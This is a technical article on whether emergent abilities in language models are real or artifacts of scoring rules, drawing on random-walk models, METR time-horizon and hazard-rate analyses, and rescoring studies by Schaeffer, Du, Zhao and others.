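| Probability of a forward step | Success, b = 1 | Success, b = 10 | Success, b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | 1.7% | under 0.000001% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 11.9% | 0.004% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 88.1% | 99.996% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.999999% |

The probability of success rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.445 to 0.555 when b is 10, but from 0.489 to 0.511 when b is 50. The range of p over which this rise happens is about 1.1/b wide. As b goes to infinity, the probability of success approaches 0 for every p below 1/2 and 1 for every p above it. The limit is discontinuous at p = 1/2, so it passes the strict test for a phase transition, with b as the size of the system and p as the quantity that varies.

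When one error is fatal, the rise also narrows as tasks get longer, but it moves towards p = 1. When recovery is possible, the rise stays at p = 1/2, so it gets steeper on a plot against scale. If p goes up by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in scale, the rise from 10% to 90% takes a 12-fold increase in scale when b is 10 and a 1.7-fold increase when b is 50. Under the power law for loss that Schaeffer and colleagues used, longer answers only moved the rise to larger models.

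The discontinuity depends on every error being recoverable. Suppose one step in 1,000 makes the task fail at once and the others behave as before. With p at 0.55 and b at 50, the task takes about 500 steps, and the probability of success drops from 99.996% to 62%. With b at 500, the probability of success is 0.8%.

### Barak's argument

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argues that such steep curves matter, though he accepts that many abrupt rises become gradual under another metric. He compares these rises to an athlete's progress in learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows continuously with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle climbs sharply once that height gets close to one metre.

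Barak still thinks some emergent abilities are real. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require several parts to go right. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning has to solve these parts in sequence, and one mistake can make the rest go wrong. Its chance of success is like the chance that several coins all land heads, which rises sharply as each coin becomes more likely to land heads. The sharp rise matters in tasks such as writing a proof, where one false step makes the whole proof invalid.

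Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same kind of curve, so the disagreement is mainly about whether "mirage" is a fair word for it. They also dispute the claim that nobody can foresee the rise. Even a real rise can be predicted if someone can measure the steps. In the forward-and-back task with b = 50, three models with p at 0.46, 0.47 and 0.48 would have success rates of 0.03%, 0.2% and 1.8%. An evaluator who saw only those rates might not expect the next models to do much better, but one who had measured p could calculate that success would reach 50% at p = 0.50 and 98% at p = 0.52.

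Such a forecast needs precise measurements, because a steep rise amplifies measurement errors as well as progress. After watching 10,000 steps, the evaluator would estimate p with a standard error of about 0.005. If the estimate were 0.50, the 95% interval would run from 0.49 to 0.51, and the forecast would range from 12% to 88%.

Barak raises the more basic difficulty that people may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Then, even with an exact forecast of a model's loss, they might be unable to predict which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation can't. The objection is weak for long addition, where the steps are known, but fairly strong for research.

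### Time horizons

Long software tasks offer a partial test of these ideas, with human working time as a rough substitute for the number of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. They worked at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on its tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's success rate:

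S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic time axis, this is an S-shaped logistic curve.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The tasks must also be coherent units of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

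Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and the best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 59 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The size of this apparent jump is uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

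In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in a news article on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that GPT-6 Astra can do jobs that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

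The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The time scale can also make progress look uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.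 A model that improves at a steady pace would seem to leap ahead between 2 and 30 minutes.

For tasks of a given length, success rises slowly on average. If β is 1, the horizon has to grow 81-fold, or double 6.3 times, to raise success from 10% to 90%. That takes almost four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and almost two years if it doubles every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon and doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days compared with 212. Success therefore took about 14 months to rise from 50% to 80%, regardless of task length. In the forward-and-back model, this rise would take less time for longer tasks.

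These averages can hide faster changes on individual tasks. METR reports that, on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Its time horizon of about two hours therefore reflects which tasks it can do more than how often it fails at each one.

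### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. In survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail, the hazard is the rate of failure at a given moment among those that have not failed yet. Ord assumed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human working time, so that

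S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks.

A chain of steps in which any error causes failure produces this curve if errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. An agent with accuracy p per step has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5/ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step multiplies the feasible length by ten. If the error rate halves every seven months, horizons at every level of reliability double over the same period, which would explain why Kwa and colleagues found similar trends at 50% and 80%.

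Ord found that this curve fits the AI agents' success rates about as well as METR's curve does, with one fewer parameter. Under this curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

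The data depart from a constant hazard in several places. Human success rates fell more slowly than the formula predicts. People succeeded about 50% of the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, only 0.18 times its 50% horizon. But this ratio is sensitive to how researchers process the data, and a later fit with different weights implies about 0.29.

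In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a new analysis based on the Weibull curve,

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the human value was 0.37. The table compares the curves for the same 50% horizon.

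| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 (AI agents) | Weibull, κ = 0.37 (humans) | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% | 67% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

A lower κ raises the success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. The Weibull and METR curves fit the observed success rates about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the METR curve does. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

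Recovery is one possible cause of a falling hazard. In a variant of the forward-and-back task, the agent fails if it falls 10 places behind its starting point, however far away the goal is. If p is 0.55, it reaches a goal 10 places ahead 88% of the time and a goal 1,000 places ahead 87% of the time. The two rates are close because nearly all failures come early, before the agent has built up a lead.

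### Changes within a task and differences between tasks

The hazard in the overall curve can also fall when every task has a constant hazard. Suppose that at every length, half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The average success rate is then 55% on one-hour tasks, 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, 55% at one hour would imply 30% at two hours and 9% at four. Ord's 2025 paper mentions this possibility in a footnote.

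Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that the problem is general. Whenever β is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly. If each task instead has a Weibull curve with its own shape k, the overall curve is compatible with any k that is at least β, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. The dispute over ion channels involved a similar ambiguity, since sums of exponentials could imitate a power law.

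Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 38% of the time, which equals the success rate for one attempt at a two-hour task. With constant hazards this is true of any mixture, because two separate hours carry the same total risk as two consecutive ones. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, and two one-hour attempts both succeed more often than one two-hour attempt. If it falls, they both succeed less often. In symbols,

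P(both attempts succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

Ruiqi Zhao used this relationship to estimate 1/k from METR's records of individual attempts. The hazard falls if 1/k is above 1 and rises if it is below 1. None of the 95% intervals that served as formal evidence lay entirely above 1, so repeated attempts gave no sign of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the intervals lay entirely below 1. In the newer data, this was true of nine of the ten most capable models when the analysis included all tasks, but of none of them when it included only tasks with measured human times.

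The method assumes that attempts at a task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a shorter one continued. METR's data cannot be used to test the last assumption because they contain no task at two different lengths. If that assumption is wrong, k might be above 1 only because difficulty for AI grows faster than human working time, not because errors compound as an agent works. Ruiqi Zhao suggests distinguishing these explanations by running agents repeatedly on longer and longer opening portions of the same task. Researchers could also insert errors to see whether agents recover from them or go on to make more.

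## Published jumps scored again with continuous metrics

Researchers can test whether a scoring rule produced a jump by scoring the same model answers again under a different rule. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind in 2023. The developers of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had already noticed that some jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this observation into predictions and tested them on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and image models. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and remains the main source for the view that jumps are artifacts of measurement.

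### GPT-3's arithmetic, marked twice

In March 2023, outside researchers could query four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. They scored each answer by both exact match and token edit distance.

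They made three predictions from the formula p^L for the pass rate. Edit distance should improve gradually where exact match jumps. With a larger test, the small models' exact-match scores should be above zero. Each extra digit in the answer should multiply the pass rate by a roughly constant factor, but add a roughly constant amount to the edit distance.

All three predictions held, at least approximately. On both tasks, when the correct answer had four or five digits, performance jumped under exact match but improved gradually under edit distance. With extra test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

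The result with extra questions is the most secure because it does not depend on changing the metric. It shows that the small models had some ability that a short test missed, but the later rise is still just as steep. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted these scores on a logarithmic vertical axis, where going from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much height as going from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that such an axis can hide a jump, since for some answer lengths accuracy still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. They are right about the steepness, but a logarithmic axis is sensible for checking whether small models score above zero.

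Four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth, because a smooth curve can pass through any four points. The two largest models also differ 26-fold in size, a gap that covers more than half of the logarithmic axis. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the smallest to get more than 1% of three-digit sums right, falls in this gap but was not available. If the average edit distance were 2.5 at 6.7 billion parameters and 0.3 at 175 billion, a steady decline and a sudden drop at 50 billion would fit the data equally well. The original evidence for a jump has a similar gap, however. Berti and colleagues add that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues did not statistically test how well their formula matched the data.

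Each of these models also came from a single training run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested how much this matters by training small models to count from one number to another. At each size they trained 250 models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. They trained the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested whether they could produce longer ones. With seed 93, accuracy jumped suddenly as model size increased, while with seed 205 it followed a nearly straight line.

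Models of different sizes trained with the same seed number are not meaningfully related, so each of these curves in effect shows one randomly chosen run per size. A series can therefore look abrupt or smooth by chance. The experiment used tiny models and an artificial task, so it does not show how large this effect was for GPT-3.

### What partial credit rewards

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, questions whether the smoother metric measures the right thing. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of a user asking a chatbot for 15 + 23, who wants only the answer 38. While 37 may be closer than −2.591, Wei considers partial credit for it unhelpful and any rule for awarding it arbitrary.

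The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) scores the arithmetic of Pythia, a family of open models, by exact match, relative error and edit similarity. Edit similarity subtracts the edit distance from the length of the longer number and divides the result by that length. The table applies these metrics to four wrong answers to 4,237 + 5,487, which is 9,724. The wrong answer 2,724 comes from Berti and colleagues.

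| Answer | Exact match | Edit distance in digits | Edit similarity | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,725 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 0.01% |
| 2,724 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 72% |
| 97,240 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 900% |
| 9,800 | 0 | 3 | 25% | 0.8% |

Edit distance can give the same score to an answer that is off by 1 and one that is off by 7,000, and a worse score to a good estimate. Relative error ranks the estimate far above the answer that is off by 7,000, but it gives little weight to the final digits, where the sum can still be wrong.

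A model can also earn partial credit with skills much simpler than addition. If it learns only how long the answer should be and guesses the digits, it will get about one digit in ten right. If it can add the last column, it will always get the last digit right, which requires no carrying. Edit distance might therefore improve gradually as the model learns these skills. The prediction about length provides some evidence against this explanation, because the pass rate fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit. One would expect this if exact match combined the same single-digit successes that edit distance counts separately.

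The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions, can also improve when a model gets no better at identifying correct answers. Suppose a small model always gives option A a probability of 70% and the other three options 10% each. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, its average Brier score is 1.02. A larger model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The larger model's score is better because lower Brier scores are better, but neither model's probabilities depend on the question.

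Still, a gradual Brier curve rules out some kinds of jump, such as a sudden gain in confident, correct answers. If a model went from assigning each of four options a 25% probability to assigning the correct one 90% on every question, its Brier score would drop from 0.75 to about 0.01.

Another worry is that someone who tries enough metrics will probably find one that makes a given jump disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues knew about the jumps before they chose their metrics, but they chose standard ones, such as the Brier score, which dates from 1950. A stronger test would be to choose the metrics in advance and apply them to new benchmarks.

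Wei accepted that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the score people care about, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Later forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues do not settle this, because they extrapolated accuracy directly and used only models that already scored above chance.

### The search through BIG-Bench

Outside researchers could not query the other model families with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really emerges, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric, but if the metric creates the jump, jumps should be concentrated in a few metrics.

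To look for possible jumps, they used a formula from BIG-Bench, whose developers called it breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues call it the emergence score. With the models in order of size and yᵢ for the performance of model i, it is

emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²).

The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. The denominator is roughly the size of a typical step from one model to the next, so the score is high when most steps are small compared with the total change. The table shows three invented series and the earlier results for GPT-3 on three-digit addition.

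| Scores of successive models | Total range | Median step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 40 points | 10 points | 4 |
| 25%, 28%, 25%, 28%, 65% | 40 points | 3 points | 13 |
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 40.1% | 40 points | 0.1 points | 400 |
| GPT-3, three-digit addition, eight models | 80.25 points | 0.25 points | 321 |

At most five of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks showed possible emergence. Several of these, including exact match and multiple-choice grade (pass or fail on the most probable option), are nonlinear or discontinuous.

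This count depends on the cut-off, which the paper's text does not state. Berti and colleagues take it to be 100, which means the typical step must be less than 1% of the total range. They consider this too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count. Their example of a jump that this cut-off excludes is a series of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, but its emergence score is only 8.5, so a cut-off of 20 would exclude it too.

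The formula also favours some metrics over others. The second and third series in the table both end with a large jump, but their scores differ by a factor of 30 because their earlier steps differ in size. Under exact match, weak models often stay very close to zero, so the typical step is tiny. On a four-option test, guessing alone can move the score by several points from one model to the next. A continuous metric that improves a little at each size also has a larger typical step, so it gets a low emergence score even if it jumps later. The small number of metrics above the cut-off is therefore partly a result of the formula.

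Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem with a second check, which used hand-assigned labels from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei's list of reported cases. Among the BIG-Bench entries, emergent abilities appeared under only four of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of those abilities appeared under either multiple-choice grade or exact match.

The strength of the 92% figure as evidence depends on how many BIG-Bench results use either of these two metrics. If nine out of ten do, about nine out of ten jumps would appear under them even if the metric had no effect. Comparing two metrics on the same task and the same models is more informative.

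The reasoning behind the search is also open to question, because a real ability doesn't have to produce a jump under every reasonable metric. In the forward-and-back task from the previous section, an evaluator who measured only the steps would see no jump, even though the agent would start finishing tasks it used to fail.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about chance findings. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which they say gives around a million combinations. Those numbers multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for some curves to look abrupt by chance.

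For a direct comparison, they used outputs from Google's LaMDA, which were available through BIG-Bench. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump under multiple-choice grade and scored them again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues note that this covered only three tasks, and that one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either. The test therefore supports the explanation for only two tasks in one model family.

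### Partial credit is not always continuous

Some reported jumps appear on metrics that give partial credit, and critics often cite them as evidence that the scoring rule is not the cause. One of these metrics is BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. It calculates the share of single words in a translation that also appear in a human reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. In the final version of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU is neither linear nor continuous. A three-word translation identical to its reference can score zero because it contains no run of four words.

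This extreme case matters little for a long text, where BLEU is only moderately nonlinear. If each word is right with probability p and errors are independent, the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p^2.5. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 then raises BLEU from 18% to 77%, while exact match on a ten-word sentence would rise from 0.1% to 35%. A large jump in BLEU on a long text therefore requires a substantial improvement in per-word accuracy. Berti and colleagues cite such a jump in French-to-English translation, which Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2022.

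### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on small photographs. As the networks grew, the average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly. The researchers then counted an image as a success only if its error was below a threshold, and for some thresholds the share of successes rose suddenly.

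They did the same with classification. Networks of increasing size became steadily better at recognising single handwritten characters or digits. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. The curves looked much like published curves for language models, including GPT-3's results on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

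These experiments show that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump in several kinds of network. A real change could produce a curve of the same shape, however, so the experiments do not establish that scoring created any particular jump in a language model. The image-error threshold also had no practical meaning, whereas someone who needs a correct sum has reason to reject an answer with one wrong digit.

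### What the authors and their critics conclude

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion before publication. They wrote in the preprint that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", and in the final version that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions they say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and in the final one they add that some might "genuinely be abruptly appearing".

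*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the argument as a claim about predictability. On this interpretation, evaluators may keep using exact match, but they should not call an ability unpredictable, and therefore emergent, if another metric makes it predictable. This is easier to defend than the claim that the improvement is unreal, but it requires a forecast that works in practice.

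Wei's remaining replies concern the shape of the curves. Some people argue that the logarithmic axis for model size creates the jumps, but Wei plotted one of the original examples on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others argue that the curve would be smooth if developers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei grants that this may be true, but replies that nobody could predict the rise from the flat part of the curve.

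Wei also cites tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply, and doubts that another metric could make this look smooth. Under the formula p^L, exact match can fall only if p falls too, so scoring each token separately would still show the decline, though it might make the later rise more gradual.

Wei also gives examples where partial credit did not remove the jump. On a task that asks models to transcribe English into phonetic symbols, even the loss has a large kink. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, praising the way the paper breaks down multistep tasks but saying that discontinuities still occur with continuous metrics and on single-step tasks.

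### Later tests on newer models

Zhao, Qin and colleagues applied a continuous metric to Qwen2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer of finished models to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

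When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. The larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model made the same transition at a smaller share of MMLU questions.

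The copies trained on 10% MMLU questions still formed separate groups when Zhao and colleagues measured their loss on the test questions, which is a continuous metric. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the copies formed a single group (p < 0.001). This is evidence that pass/fail scoring did not cause the split. In some other mixtures, separate groups were visible in loss but not in accuracy. The copies' loss on the training text, by contrast, formed one smooth group.

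This is good evidence that a continuous metric does not always remove a sharp difference between models. But the difference was partly in answer format, because the copies that scored near zero had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice response. The experiment also compared copies of the same size, so it did not directly measure a jump with scale. Zhao and colleagues argue that a single run either learns the skill or doesn't, while the probability of learning it grows gradually with scale. A series with one run per size can then jump when one model fails to learn the skill and the next larger one learns it.

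*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but cites several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. It does not settle which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

A much larger comparison found no sudden jumps like those in the earlier examples, even without changing the metric. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang analysed a public leaderboard of open models, with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Performance changed continuously with model size on all twelve, often in waves. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones.

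The large number of models makes this strong evidence against a universal size at which an ability appears. It is weaker evidence against jumps within a model family, because the leaderboard combines models with different designs and training data. If ten equally common families each jumped from 25% to 75% at a different size, the average would rise in steps of only five points.

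## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Some sudden changes persist when researchers measure probabilities or loss instead of passes and fails. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University published an early set of examples in 2024, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They considered model size a poor measure of progress, partly because the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model family, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. They instead plotted test scores against pretraining loss, the average per-token loss on the large body of text that a model first learns from.

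### A bend at a loss of 2.2

Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. They used the same mixture of text and the same 12 tests for all 31 models.

On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, the three main models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct token. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on these four tests.

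| Test | Content | Answers | Questions | Also scored with continuous metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English exam questions | Multiple choice | 14,042 | Yes |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | Multiple choice | 1,346 | Yes |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Open | 1,319 | No |
| GSM8K-Chinese | The same kind of problems in Chinese | Open | 1,212 | No |

For MMLU and C-Eval, the continuous metrics were the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved slightly before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for guessing evenly among four options.

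The evidence is strongest for MMLU. With 14,042 questions, luck moves a guessing model's score by about 0.4 percentage points, so a gain of two points before the threshold would have been visible. The evidence is weaker for the two mathematics tests, which require an exact answer after several steps of reasoning. A model that solves one GSM8K problem in 1,000 on average could quite easily score zero, so the flat stretches on these tests may be a floor effect of exact-match scoring.

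Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so the curve has a bend and not a step. Du and colleagues rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero and write

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. If f starts from zero at η, the score passes through every value on its way up. For a fixed amount of training text, they also assume that loss depends on the number of parameters N as

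L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no model of this kind can get below. Setting L equal to η gives the model size at which the score starts to rise:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

This would explain why a plot against model size is flat and then rises, even though the loss does not change suddenly.

A bend can still be a sign of a phase transition in the strict sense. In a second-order transition, a quantity such as magnetization is zero on one side of the critical point and grows from zero on the other. In a finite system the corner is rounded, and it gets sharper as the system grows. The three main models can be used to check for this roughly, treating parameter count as the system size and loss as the quantity that varies. Points from all three fell on the same curve, so the corner did not visibly sharpen over a 21-fold increase in size. This is evidence against a second-order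 transition of this kind, although there were only three sizes and system size could be defined differently.

### Does the answer format explain the bend?

A model might know the answer to an exam question but not how to express it as A, B, C or D. Its score would then rise when it learned the format, which is less interesting than gaining the knowledge. MMLU is known for this problem.

Two comparisons suggest that format is not the whole explanation. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, yet scores on it improved from the start. GSM8K is not multiple-choice but showed the same threshold as MMLU. The first comparison is stronger evidence, because a model that can pick the right letter on RACE has learned the format. The second is less convincing if exact-match scoring hid earlier progress on GSM8K. Du and colleagues suggest that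 the four tests are harder than the other eight, but they did not test this by varying difficulty.

Du and colleagues also dispute the best-known evidence on the other side, the smooth Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA. The published scores look too low unless they were divided by the number of options. If they were, guessing would score 0.25 on a question with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. By that standard, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, so the smooth improvement among smaller models may have had nothing to do with choosing correct answers. This argument depends on Du and colleagues' assumption about the division, but any Brier curve is weaker evidence without a line showing the score for guessing.

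Another developer's models could reach the same ability at a loss other than 2.2, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Du and colleagues found that loss also predicted scores in LLaMA and Pythia, but they could not look for the threshold in those models because Pythia's largest model never rose above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released the necessary checkpoints.

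### Training as a Markov process

Each point on those curves comes from one training run, and another run of the same size might have turned out differently. A training run is a random process too, and it is a Markov process if its state includes enough detail.

The weights, or parameters, are not enough to predict how training will continue, because optimizers, the programs that update the weights, usually keep running averages of earlier updates. Suppose two runs have the same value for some weight, and the current batch of text gives no reason to change it. If the running average is +1 in one run and −1 in the other, and the optimizer keeps 90% of it at each step, the next averages are +0.9 and −0.9, so the two weights move in opposite directions. A record of the weights alone treats states with different futures as the same, like the weather diary that recorded only snow or no snow.

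If the state also includes the optimizer's averages and the order of the remaining training data, the next state depends only on the present one. If a random seed fixes that order in advance, the run is deterministic once it starts, and the only randomness is in the choice of seed.

Suppose a researcher labels each finished training run a success or a failure. This coarse-grains the run's final state, much as pass/fail grading coarse-grains a finished answer. Each model size has its own training process and therefore its own probability of success, q. Each run produces one label, not a sequence, so the labelling cannot create spurious memory. It can still mislead, because a cut-off divides any spread of scores into two groups, even if most runs score close to the cut-off. Researchers have to examine the original scores to find out whether there really are two kinds of run.

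### Two kinds of training run

The counting models and the altered copies of Qwen2.5 in the previous section come from a larger study by Zhao and colleagues that covers four tasks. The following experiments are from its February 2026 version.

| Task | What the models had to do | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Learn from sums of up to 35 digits, then add longer numbers | 200 |
| Counting | Learn from sequences of up to 30 numbers, then count further | 250 |
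| MMLU | Relearn exam questions after losing their last layers | 80 (20 for the larger model, according to the appendix) |
| English questions | Turn statements into questions | 80 |

In the addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers and the width of each layer separately. At many sizes, some runs learned to add 40-digit numbers well and others failed almost completely, with few in between.

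They checked whether exact match had created this split. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged over sums. This metric is continuous and reflects rare errors better than the average loss does. If 39 tokens have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 2.3, the average is only 0.07, but the answer has just a 7% chance of being right. The runs still formed two clusters under the new metric. In the counting experiment, the failing runs were more spread out.

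Zhao and colleagues identified separate groups among the copies of Qwen2.5 using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data are from the closest distribution with a single peak. They report that the test was also significant for the English questions but don't give a value.

In that experiment, the models trained on sentences such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit every training question. The simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, and the correct English rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

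With three layers, the models' accuracy on such sentences clustered around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The six-layer models applied a rule consistently, but for some seeds it was the wrong one. The right and wrong rules are different ways of solving the task, so no metric would merge the two groups of runs.

### How a gradual change in odds produces a jump

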